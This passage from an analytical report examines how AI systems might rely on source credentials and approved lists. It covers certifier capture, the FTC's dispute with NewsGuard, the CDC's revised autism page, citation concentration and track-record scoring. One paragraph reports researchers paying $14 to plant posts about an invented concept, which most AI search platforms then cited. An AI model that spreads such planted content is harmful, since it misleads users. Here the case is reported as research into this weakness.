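A live credential check is only as reliable as the record it reads. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies fact-checkers, publishes a dated page for each badge. In mid-2024, IFCN's *The Washington Post Fact Checker* (2023) showed a badge that was issued on 18 May 2023 and had expired a year later. Software could easily read those dates, but they don't show whether the newspaper had failed a review or was waiting for one.

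The same page carried a notice that the network's site was temporarily unavailable for maintenance. An AI system needs a rule for sites it can't check during such an outage. If it treats them as uncertified, it loses all the certifier's sites at once. If it relies on their last known status, it continues to count expired certificates. A short grace period would cover maintenance but not a permanent closure like Health On the Net's.

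Random re-inspection is aimed at publishers who behave well only when they expect a visit. Suppose a certifier inspects each site once per calendar year, on a random, unannounced day. An accidental lapse would then last seven months on average, instead of six with a fixed annual date, because the gap between two inspections could be almost two years. But a dishonest publisher could no longer clean up its site just before the review. It could still lower its standards after an early inspection, so the certifier would need to visit some sites twice in the same year.

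The certifier could also use a random sample to estimate what proportion of sites with the logo were breaking the code, the question Eysenbach asked in 2000. Inspecting 400 sites for 80 minutes each would take one assessor about 530 hours, or roughly four months. If the true share was 10%, the estimate would usually be within three percentage points of it. To include copied seals, the certifier would first have to crawl the web for all sites that display the logo, then draw the sample from those.

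Dated snapshots are best suited to training data. A developer using a crawl from 2015 could check each page against the certifier's list for that year, so if a site changed hands in 2023, its old pages would still count as certified and its new ones would not. Certifiers would have to preserve their past lists, which is difficult when they close. Snapshots are less useful for retrieval, because a system that answered only from the version of a page an assessor had seen would be safe from later tampering but would miss corrections and new medical advice.

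Tying a credential to the owner would have required The Hairpin's buyer to apply for a new one. It would also let an honest publisher move to a new web address without reapplying. But the certifier would need to verify each owner's legal identity, as the issuers of extended validation certificates did, and find out about every sale. Public registration records often omit the owner's name, so the certifier might have to rely on the seller or the buyer to report the sale.

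## Pressure on certifiers and on certified sources

The fifth premise concerns whether paying clients or governments can capture a certifier, or a source that already has its credential. In a large field experiment, economists tested a way to reduce clients' influence. The evidence on governments and sources comes from individual cases, which show what can happen but not how often.

### Certifiers that depend on their clients' fees

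A certifier that refuses an applicant loses a fee, and a reputation for strictness may drive away other applicants. But its certificates have value only while people trust them. In the economist Roland Strausz's model of this trade-off, in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2005), a certifier stays honest only if it will earn more in future from its reputation than a client would pay now for a false certificate.

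Suppose a certifier makes $500 a year in profit on each of its 600 members, and a dishonest site offers it $10,000 for a lenient review. There is a 1% chance that the public finds out, and exposure would cost the certifier three years' profit.

| Members | Yearly profit per member | Three years' profit | Expected loss from one false certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | $500 | $900,000 | $9,000 |
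| 600 | $1,000 | $1,800,000 | $18,000 |
| 300 | $500 | $450,000 | $4,500 |

With 600 members at $500 each, the certifier gains by accepting the offer. It would refuse if it made twice as much on each member, but would be even more tempted if a competitor took half its members. Strausz also concluded, more generally, that honest certification needs high prices and favours a single large certifier with a lot to lose.

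Both conclusions are awkward for website credentials, because high prices exclude small publishers and a single certifier gives a government only one organisation to pressure. But certifiers also have motives other than profit. Health On the Net charged at most €325, and there is no sign that it sold certificates to sites that didn't deserve them.

Inspectors have a reason to be lenient even without a bribe. If clients can choose their inspector, one with a reputation for being easy gets more work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

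NewsGuard is more like the agency paid by investors, because it sells ratings to the people who use them. The Journalism Trust Initiative is closer to an agency paid by the issuers it rates, because a news outlet pays the firm that audits it. This doesn't show that the audits are lenient, but an AI developer would have reason to ask how often auditors fail a paying outlet.

### The Gujarat experiment

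Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit. Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor each year. The auditor measures emissions on three visits and reports to the state regulator.

Auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. The rules required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify anyone who filed a false report. But the regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them.

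The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new arrangement, which ran for two years from 2009.

| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
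| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors falsely reported readings as within the legal limit in 29% of cases. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new arrangement reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

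Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, which had the most to fear once the reports were believable.

Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the problem was mainly the incentives rather than a few dishonest auditors. This is the best evidence that a certifier's design can reduce capture by clients.

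The researchers tested the whole design as one package, so it is less clear which part produced the results. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A randomly assigned auditor can still take money from a factory if nobody repeats the readings, and repeating them does little if factories can keep hiring the most lenient auditor. They also found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

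A website certifier could copy most of this. Publishers would pay into a common fund, the fund would assign assessors at random, and a second assessor would repeat one review in five. For 8,000 sites at 80 minutes each, the repeat reviews would take about 2,100 hours a year, a little more than one full-time assessor's work.

The repeat reviews would be less precise than in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet. HONcode assessments were reproducible only 80% to 95% of the time, so honest assessors would often disagree. The certifier would have to look for assessors whose disagreements consistently favoured the site. A false article could still pass both reviews if the criteria covered only process.

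A bigger difference is that the audits in Gujarat were compulsory. A factory that didn't submit one risked closure, although about three in ten still submitted none in a given year. Random assignment stops a publisher from choosing its assessor within a scheme, but the publisher can still apply to an easier scheme or do without a seal. An AI developer could limit this by accepting only certifiers that use random assignment and repeat reviews. The developer would then be doing the regulator's job, and the factories in Gujarat cut their pollution only when the regulator's penalties gave them a reason to.

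### The French dispute over a media label

Public money frees a certifier from its clients but makes it dependent on a government. In France, even the suspicion of government involvement caused a political row in late 2025. In an exchange recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Liberté de la presse*, published on 3 December, Matthieu Bloch, a deputy from a right-wing party, accused President Emmanuel Macron of planning a label to separate good media from bad, and compared the idea to Glavlit, the Soviet censorship office. He also objected to a video in which the president's office criticised a private television channel the evening before.

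Rachida Dati, the culture minister, replied that neither the president nor the government had ever planned to label media outlets. She said Macron was concerned about how unchecked social media content, some of it the result of foreign interference, affects young people. She added that some press groups had wanted a certification that would guarantee professional ethics, and that it would apply to traditional media of the left and the right alike. The Journalism Trust Initiative offers this kind of certification, although Dati didn't name it in her answer.

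Both politicians rejected a state label, so the remaining dispute was whether a private one would stay independent if a government approved it. The Journalism Trust Initiative publishes its criteria and outside firms do the audits, so a minister would find it hard to change the result for one outlet. A government could still gain influence by attaching subsidies or legal advantages to the certificate. Outlets that refused to apply on principle would then lose money, whatever the quality of their reporting.

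Suspicion of interference could also distort the credential, even if nobody interfered. If outlets critical of the government stayed away because they thought the label belonged to Macron, the list of certified outlets would lean towards his supporters. An AI system that favoured certified outlets would then have an unintended political bias. The French government doesn't seem eager to back labels in general, since it also rejected the Info-Score Santé, the proposed letter grade for health sources.

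### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has put pressure on NewsGuard, a private media ratings company, partly through the company's customers. Most of the history is in the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who later became FTC chair, wrote that NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media, possibly in breach of antitrust law. The next month he called for an investigation and said that NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass".

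In May 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records about its ratings, methods and communications, and to identify the outlets it had rated since 2018. NewsGuard turned over more than 41,000 pages. The FTC also approved the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, on conditions that effectively prevented Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings.

NewsGuard asked the FTC to cancel the demand in January 2026 and sued the following month, represented by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group (FIRE, 2026). Its lawyers described the ratings as "quintessential journalistic activity" that the First Amendment protects. NewsGuard argued that the FTC was punishing it because the agency falsely believed the ratings disfavour conservative views. It says that its criteria are transparent and apolitical, and that outlets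 across the political spectrum have complained about low scores.

The FTC says it was investigating collusion in digital advertising. *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the agency told the court NewsGuard could not show retaliation and had misrepresented Ferguson's remarks. In March the FTC rejected NewsGuard's petition and ruled that its own demand did not violate the First Amendment.

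The FTC withdrew the demand on 16 April 2026, telling the court it no longer needed the records. It had just reached a settlement with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars them from directing an advertiser's money according to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made matters worse by extending the Omnicom restriction to more of its potential customers.

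A federal judge refused to issue a preliminary injunction against the FTC. One of NewsGuard's lawyers said this was because the company had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, arguing that the agency was restricting its speech by imposing a financial burden (MLex, *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*, 2026). Appeals judges questioned its lawyer about the alleged irreparable harm, apparently in early October 2026 (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

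The order of events supports NewsGuard's account, because Ferguson criticised its ratings before the FTC demanded its records. But an agreement among advertisers to boycott certain outlets could break antitrust law even if every rating were accurate, so the FTC could also have had a legitimate reason to investigate. The settlement is harder to explain as a remedy for collusion alone, because it restricts how an agency can use judgments of accuracy and professional standards. Those judgments are the main things a source credential is meant to convey.

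NewsGuard's fairly good agreement with other raters doesn't resolve the charge of bias, since they could all share one.

There is no sign that NewsGuard has changed a rating under pressure, so this is at most a case of attempted influence. It still shows that a government can hurt a certifier without changing its criteria, by discouraging customers from buying its ratings. The settlement concerns advertising and doesn't stop an AI developer from buying ratings, but a developer that needs the government's approval for its own merger might decide not to risk buying them.

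### China's standard for training data

The Chinese government influences the choice of sources directly. In February 2024 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published security requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Before collecting text from a source, a developer has to assess a sample of it, and should not collect from that source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The developer repeats the check after collection, with the same limit.

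The government's stated aims for regulating generative AI include protecting national security and the public interest. The content it classes as illegal includes pornography and incitement to violence, which many developers elsewhere also filter out, and material that the authorities regard as a threat to state power or national unity.

The method is better than checking a site's paperwork in that somebody has to look at what the source publishes. But the check measures compliance with the government's categories, not accuracy. If 6% of a newspaper's articles dealt with forbidden political subjects, the developer would have to exclude the whole newspaper from the training data, even if all its articles were true.

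### The CDC page on autism and vaccines

A government can also change what a trusted source publishes. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had long been one of the most widely trusted sources on vaccines. On 19 November 2025, the CDC changed its page on autism and vaccines, as Disability Scoop reported the next day in *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025). It made a smaller change in July 2026.

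| Part of the page | Before 19 November 2025 | After 19 November 2025 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main statement | Studies have shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism" | "Vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" | Same as after 19 November |
| Heading | "Vaccines do not cause autism" | Same words, with an asterisk | Same words, with a note |
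| Note | None | The heading remains because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy | The root causes of autism are unknown, and the department supports further research |

CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services had come up with the new text. CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* reports that the appointees had an employee in the acting director's office post it without consulting the agency's specialists. Previously, staff had changed the page only after consulting experts at two of the CDC's national centres. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, later told The New York Times that he had personally ordered the change.

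Department spokesman Andrew Nixon called it a "common-sense update" in line with "gold standard science". He argued that studies had not definitively ruled out a link, and that health agencies had ignored research into possible biological mechanisms.

The evidence against a link between childhood vaccines and autism is unusually strong. Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) quotes a statement by Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, citing more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people in seven countries. The studies found no link. No study can completely exclude a very small or rare effect, but the same is true of any product that people consider safe. If evidence had to exclude every such effect, almost no statement that something is harmless would count as evidence-based.

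The page now contradicts itself, since the heading rejects a link and the text below calls that rejection unfounded. Politics explains both the heading and the latest note. Cassidy, a doctor who chairs the Senate health committee, had obtained the promise to keep the heading. According to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026), he said the CDC made the July change as a "sign of good faith" while seeking his support for its next director. He agreed to back the nominee but still called the page wrong.

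### How a rule for government agencies treats the page

The CDC qualified under the National Academy of Medicine group's shortcut for government bodies on 18 November 2025, and still did on 20 November. The public accountability that the shortcut relies on had some effect, since a senator with a vote to offer got a note rewritten, but the main statement stayed the same.

The previous section's remedies for gaming would not have caught the change either. The CDC's domain hadn't lapsed, no outside company had rented the page, and a live check of the agency's status would have returned the same result as before.

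Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, and the system uses Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's priors. The similarities here are invented.

| Page | Position on a link | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC page | Not ruled out | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Another country's health agency | No link | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Review in a medical journal | No link | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
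| Blog of a pediatric practice | No link | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The CDC page ranks first and the pediatricians' page last, but pediatricians have started to replace the CDC as a source. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many can no longer direct families to the agency and that some are creating their own information. A rule that favours government agencies would rank that material below the CDC page it is meant to correct.

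The rule doesn't fail completely in this example, because the journal and the foreign agency also score well and the model also receives their answers. A list is safer if its sources don't all report to the same people. The CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health all belong to Kennedy's department, so they aren't three independent sources. CBS News found that other health agency pages on the subject had not changed by the following afternoon, but Kennedy, who ordered the one change, could have ordered changes to those pages too.

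Removing the CDC from the list would be a crude response because it would also exclude thousands of pages on subjects such as food poisoning. But a rating for the whole site would miss the problem. If the site had 10,000 pages and one became false, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.01 percentage points, but anyone who asks about vaccines and autism is likely to get that page. The CDC's change made national news within a day, so a developer whose staff maintained the list could quickly have made an exception for the page.

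Training data can include both versions of the statement under the same address, because web crawls from before November 2025 contain the old version and later crawls can contain the new one. A model trained with address labels would therefore get opposite claims from one trusted source, and only a date could show which came first. The date would not be enough to identify the correct claim, because the newer version is the wrong one.

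It is unclear whether chatbots began to repeat the new wording. A researcher could test this by asking a chatbot the same questions with search results that include the old CDC page, the new one, or no CDC page. Comparing the answers would show how much the new wording affected them and whether the other sources on the list were enough to correct it.

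## Approved lists compared with judging each page or a track record

A developer whose approved list included the CDC in November 2025 had to decide whether one false page was enough reason to change it. No list should change after every error, but the sixth premise is that lists become so fixed that new, small or corrected sources can't displace the ones already there. AI systems cite a few sites very heavily, though nobody has shown that approved lists cause this or that the heavy citation keeps out better newcomers. Developers could instead judge each page, check each claim or record how accurate a source's documents turn out to be. These methods can react faster than a list, but they need some way to tell what is true, and listed sources are often the easiest reference to find.

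### When a list should change

Most sources probably become more or less reliable only slowly, so a good list should change slowly too. A list has ossified only if it no longer responds when a source's reliability changes or a reliable new source appears. One way to measure this is:

response rate = sources the list correctly added or removed ÷ sources it should have added or removed

Suppose two lists of 1,000 sources each make two correct changes in a year.

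| | Stable list | Ossified list |
|---|---|---|
| Sources it should have added or removed | 2 | 50 |
| Sources it added or removed | 2 | 2 |
| Response rate | 100% | 4% |

Counting the changes alone would not distinguish these lists. Calculating the response rate would require measuring reliability independently of the list, including for sources that aren't on it. Nobody appears to have done this for a list that an AI company uses.

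Lists can also be out of date because people keep using an old copy. Alwasiak and colleagues' system, which gave unrated domains a zero, used ratings published in 2023, so a news site founded in 2024 would have failed however good it was. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, searched the same ratings for 1,795 news sites that AI systems had cited that spring, and found only 1,283 of them.

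### How a listed source could stay listed

An approved list could become harder to change the longer AI systems rely on it. A system that favours listed sources cites them more often. The citations bring readers and income, and the income pays for the editors, corrections and certification fees that help a source pass its next review. Unlisted competitors lose readers, cut staff and do worse when they are reviewed.

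So far, AI citations bring few readers. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports figures from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of client websites. Chatbots supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views from referrals. Over two years, referrals from traditional search engines fell by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. Axios suggests that large publishers lost less because readers know their names and visit them directly. Chartbeat's figures don't link these declines to any approved list.

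Licensing deals may matter more for income. The British think tank IPPR gave four AI tools 100 news queries, and its *Revealed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its answers and the BBC in none. The Guardian has a licensing agreement covering ChatGPT, while the BBC has tried to block AI companies. But the Guardian was also the top source on Google's Gemini, at 53%, so the agreement probably isn't the whole explanation. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, used the BBC for 52.5% of the queries that produced a summary. Perplexity used it for 36%, even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers, as Tobitt (2026) points out in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*.

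Nobody seems to have tested the last step, in which income from AI companies helps a source stay on a list. If a developer builds the list from a measure of popularity such as PageRank, being listed can help a source stay listed even without payment, because readers who find the site through AI answers may link to it and raise its score.

### How concentrated AI citations are

Several studies have measured what share of citations goes to the most-cited sites. Yang counted only news citations. Liu, Hong and colleagues (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026) counted every citation in answers from ten Chinese and English platforms. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) covers four well-known AI systems.

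| Study | Sites counted | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | Top 20 news outlets | 28.5% (Perplexity) | 67.3% (OpenAI) |
| Liu and colleagues | Top 20 domains | 20.5% | 70.8% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Top 25 domains | 15.6% (Copilot) | 31.6% (Perplexity) |

Some studies instead use the Gini index, where 0 means every site gets the same number of citations and 1 means one site gets them all. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) reports values between 0.63 and 0.83 for questions about products and services. But the index can rise when a system starts to cite more small outlets, which can make the system appear to favour the big ones. In Yang's data, Perplexity had a higher Gini than Google's models, although its top 20 outlets took a smaller share of citations. Its Gini was higher because it cited 1,430 different outlets, many of them once or twice.

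Whether these shares are high depends on the comparison. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares the concentration of AI citations with that of outlets' web traffic, using an index that competition regulators apply to mergers. The index squares each outlet's percentage share and adds the results, so ten equal outlets score 1,000 and a single outlet scores 10,000. In the median country, citations were between 1.23 times (Grok) and 2.08 times (Gemini) as concentrated as traffic. Part of this gap may be unavoidable, since an AI answer cites only a few sources.

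Carragher also calculated that if all ordinary search traffic passed through AI Overviews and readers went to outlets in proportion to their citations, ownership concentration in the United States would rise by 33%, compared with about 10% from the October 2026 merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. This is only a scenario, because nobody has tracked outlets long enough to learn whether readers follow citations. The low click rates suggest that most don't.

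AI citations don't look especially concentrated compared with ordinary search results. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries and found that six AI systems spread their citations slightly more evenly over domains than Google or Bing did, although the difference wasn't significant for every system. They also found that 37% of the domains appeared only in AI results. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found that AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than Google's ordinary results to use popular, government or educational websites, but more likely to use Google's own.

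These findings are compatible, because search engines already concentrated attention before chatbots existed. They don't establish ossification. All except *Don't Measure Once* are snapshots, and none checked whether better newcomers failed to gain attention. Some of the concentration may be justified. OpenAI's models relied most on a few outlets, with Reuters and the Associated Press alone receiving 35% of their news citations, but they also cited the largest share of highly rated sources, 96% compared with Perplexity's 90%.

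### Small publishers and other languages

In a Canadian study, *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked four companies' models about 2,267 news stories with web search turned off. The models named the public broadcaster CBC as a source 238 times, the Toronto Star 10 times and the Montreal Gazette once. Regional papers were almost absent, but the test gave them little chance because every story came from a national outlet's coverage. French-language outlets appeared in only 10% of answers about French-language stories, partly because about four in five answers in either language cited no source.

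Guardian Australia's *Australian journalism ‘sidelined’ in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows* describes a similar pattern in 434 summaries produced for a user in Australia. Copilot often used CNN, the BBC and the American network ABC, and the Australian sources it used were mostly large outlets.

Small sources can still appear in AI answers when the system searches the web. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) followed daily AI answers for 90 days and included a market of small software vendors that the models had little information about. Those vendors held a stable place in the answers only when the search found evidence about them. With a strict approved list, the search would miss any vendor whose evidence was on an unlisted site.

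A list made for English may not carry over to other languages. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese and English platforms cited largely separate sets of sites. Across all ten platforms, any two top-20 lists shared about seven sites on average. Carragher found that when questions were in a country's own language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when questions were in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. In those two countries, an approved list could help counteract the state's dominance, provided that the state did not choose the list.

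### When a source is the wrong unit

A more basic objection is that pages within a single source can vary too much for anyone to judge the source as a whole. *Synthetic Sources?* reports the share of each site's cited pages that were probably AI-generated, which was 4% for PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical papers, 12% for Reddit, 45% for the Times of India and 100% for several obscure sites. A filter against AI-generated text could safely exclude those obscure sites entirely, but it would have to check each Times of India article. AI-generated pages aren't necessarily wrong, and detection software makes mistakes.

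The strongest evidence about the harm that good sources can do concerns Facebook during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout in 2021. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, ran experiments with 18,725 participants to find out how vaccine-related posts affected people's willingness to get vaccinated. They used crowdsourcing and machine learning to extend these estimates to 13,206 links, then weighted each link's effect by how many people had seen it:

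total effect = effect on each viewer × number of views

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more persuasive when people saw them, but few people did. Unflagged stories that still implied vaccines were harmful got hundreds of millions of views, and many came from mainstream outlets. CIDRAP's *Study*, a summary from an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that unflagged stories lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, about 46 times the 0.05 points for flagged ones.

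One such story, in the Chicago Tribune, reported that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after getting a vaccine. The Tribune's combined rating is well above the 0.7 cutoff discussed earlier, so a source filter would have admitted the article. A check for false statements would have admitted it too, because the doctor did die. The problem was what readers inferred from the story. The finding is an argument against relying on lists, but not necessarily for page-level fact-checking.

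The 46-fold figure calls for some caution because it measures what people intended to do, not how many skipped a vaccine. Facebook also limited the reach of flagged links, so filtering may partly explain their small total effect. And unlike a Facebook headline, a chatbot that retrieves the Tribune's story can add that doctors give millions of vaccinations and some recipients will die of other causes soon afterwards.

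A leading source can also be wrong about a central fact and slow to correct the error. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as a "FACT" on Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists backed an open letter urging health authorities to recognise airborne spread. WHO changed its position gradually and did not use the word "airborne" in its public guidance until late 2021. A system that ranked WHO first would have favoured the wrong answer for more than a year.

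As with the CDC, removing WHO from the list would have excluded good pages on other subjects. The list need not have become outdated, because its rating of WHO as a whole could have been fair throughout. The system needed a way to rank better evidence on this one question above WHO's page. In the online discussion after Cherian reported the HONcode's closure, Thomas Krichel raised the same worry about a mark that guaranteed accuracy, because science depends on people constantly challenging existing information.

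### Scoring each page

A language model can read a page and score it, much as classifiers already do for training data. The audit by Jin and colleagues gives some reason to prefer such page scores to source scores, though they checked answers from only nine systems, too few to settle the matter. Across those systems, the correlation between the accuracy scores of cited pages and the share of right answers was about 0.8, or about 0.6 without GPT-5, the best system. The correlation for domain reputation almost disappeared without GPT-5.

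The instructions for the model that graded the pages could bring back an approved list. A page could score five out of five for accuracy only if it used primary sources such as government publications. News sources earned four points, and a plausible claim with no links earned three. A doctor who explained a trial correctly from memory would therefore score lower than a blogger who linked to the CDC's revised statement on autism, unless the grader already knew that the statement was wrong.

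The grader relies on its own training data, which raises the question of which sources that data came from. A model can identify an old myth that many pages have debunked, but it has little information for judging last week's research. Style can also skew its scores, as the experiment with Wikipedia-style rewriting showed. Scoring pages also costs more, because the grader needs the full text. Jin and colleagues found that it did noticeably worse with summaries or excerpts.

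### Checking claims against independent documents

Another approach ignores who published a page and checks whether other documents support its claims. The software splits an answer into claims, searches for documents about each one, and uses a model to classify each document as supporting or contradicting the claim.

Suppose that documents on a yes-or-no question are right 70% of the time, and that either answer is equally likely to begin with. If one document supports a claim, the odds that it is true are 7 to 3. If three independent documents support it, the odds are:

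7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 12.7 to 1, or 93%

But if the second and third documents copied the first, they add no evidence, and the probability is still 70%. The method also fails when most documents are wrong. If only 40% are right about a popular health myth, agreement among three independent ones lowers the probability to 23%.

Most pages seem to be right about well-established facts, as Mohri and colleagues' search of Common Crawl suggested. Relying on a simple count of pages looks riskier on subjects where misinformation is common, since Yao and colleagues' models did little better than guessing when given ten mixed pages. But those models could weigh the pages in any way, so the test did not measure how well a simple count works.

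It is hard to establish that sources are independent. Websites reprint the same agency reports, and someone can manufacture agreement cheaply. A marketing vendor charged Liu and colleagues $14 to publish 13 posts about an invented research topic on five platforms. In a separate test, eight of ten AI search platforms cited the researchers' own posts about a made-up concept within a week. No document contradicted the concept because nobody else had written about it.

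Official sources can depend on one another too. In spring 2020, many public health pages followed WHO's guidance on airborne spread, so counting each page as separate confirmation would have made WHO's error look better supported than it was. A developer could count owners instead of pages, and Carragher's records of who owns 9,761 news sites could help. Counting owners uses information about sources without requiring anyone to decide which are trustworthy. It would not detect when two separately owned newspapers had relied on the same press release.

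### Keeping a track record

A system can also learn a source's reliability from how its past documents turned out. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, designed one for sources with different owners. Every source starts with a score of 10. The system retrieves documents from several sources, ranks them and writes an answer. It then estimates how much each document contributed, for instance by leaving out sentences and measuring how much the answer changes. If that contribution is *f*, the update is:

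- right answer: new score = old score + *f*
- wrong answer: new score = old score − *f*

For the next question, the system ranks each document by a weighted average of its relevance and its source's score, after scaling the scores to between 0 and 1. A second score, which records whether the model used a source's documents at all, determines how often the system consults that source.

Lu and colleagues tested this with six simulated sources that ranged from uncorrupted to completely corrupted. The sources all had the same documents in one version of the test and different documents in the other. The table shows the share of right answers, which for the system that kept scores was measured after 500 practice questions.

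| Model | Sources' documents | Corrupted, no scores | Corrupted, with scores | All sources clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Same | 30.6% | 42.7% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3B | Different | 28.7% | 30.6% | 44.2% |
| Llama 8B | Same | 37.4% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama 8B | Different | 34.4% | 37.4% | 49.0% |

When the sources had the same documents, tracking each source's record recovered most of the lost accuracy. The clean source's share of the documents used rose from about 40% in the first hundred questions to over 80% later. When the sources had different documents, which is much closer to how real websites are, the gain was small because the system favoured the clean source even when a less reliable one had the relevant document.

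The method scores sources for accuracy using users' feedback or questions with known answers. Feedback is a poor guide to medical facts, since a patient who asks whether two drugs interact usually can't tell whether the answer was right. Yang examined 1,534 choices between pairs of AI answers and found no significant link between users' preferences and the quality of the news sources cited. Known answers can also be wrong. If they had come from official guidance in 2020, a source that correctly called COVID-19 airborne would have lost points. Lu and colleagues store the scores on a blockchain, which makes them hard to alter secretly but doesn't correct bad feedback.

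Track records can also become slow to change. Suppose a source contributes 0.3 to each of 300 right answers, so its score rises from 10 to 100. If a new owner then fills it with false articles, it takes 300 wrong answers to bring the score back to 10. A developer could reduce every old score by 1% before each update, so that recent answers count for more. The same source would then reach a score of about 29 and fall back to 10 after about 40 wrong answers. However, a good source would also lose its standing faster after a run of bad luck.

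Estimating the accuracy of a source that is right 90% of the time to within five percentage points takes about 140 checked answers. But in *Synthetic Sources?*, 72% to 88% of the domains each system cited were cited no more than twice. Most of the web would therefore never build a track record, so a system would need to reserve some places for untested sources or judge their pages another way.

### Wikipedia's list of sources

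English Wikipedia's public list of "perennial sources" avoids some of these problems. Its volunteer editors started the list to record the outcomes of arguments they kept having about the same publications. Each entry links to the discussions behind it, which anyone can read or join. The ratings run from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", for sources that editors should normally avoid, with a middle category for sources they don't agree on. A source that isn't on the list has no rating, so editors judge it on its merits instead of giving it a score of zero.

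Ratings can also depend on topic and date. Editors rate Fox News lower on politics and science than on other subjects. They rated the technology site CNET generally reliable for articles published before October 2020, but generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began to publish articles written by AI. A single score for the whole site would have been too low for the old articles or too high for the new ones. Any editor can reopen a discussion if a source changes, but this takes time and persistence, so a rating may remain after the reasons for it no longer apply.

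Evidence on the list's effects is limited. Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues reported in 2023 that sources Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable made up less than 1% of its references, which they credited to the editors' efforts to remove them. But the share was already low before the list existed, so the list can't be the only reason. In a second study, they found that sources the English editors had rejected still appeared in other language editions, which make their own decisions.

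Critics object that the list favours the left. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, has called for an end to what he considers source blacklists. Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza found that Wikipedia's choice of news sources had a moderate liberal leaning, even after accounting for the outlets' reliability. Their reliability ratings came from an outside rater that could itself be biased, so the finding doesn't settle whether individual decisions were wrong. The editors also have no independent standard to check their decisions against. They rely on argument and on what fact-checkers and other publications have reported, which gives the established press some influence over which of its competitors count as reliable.

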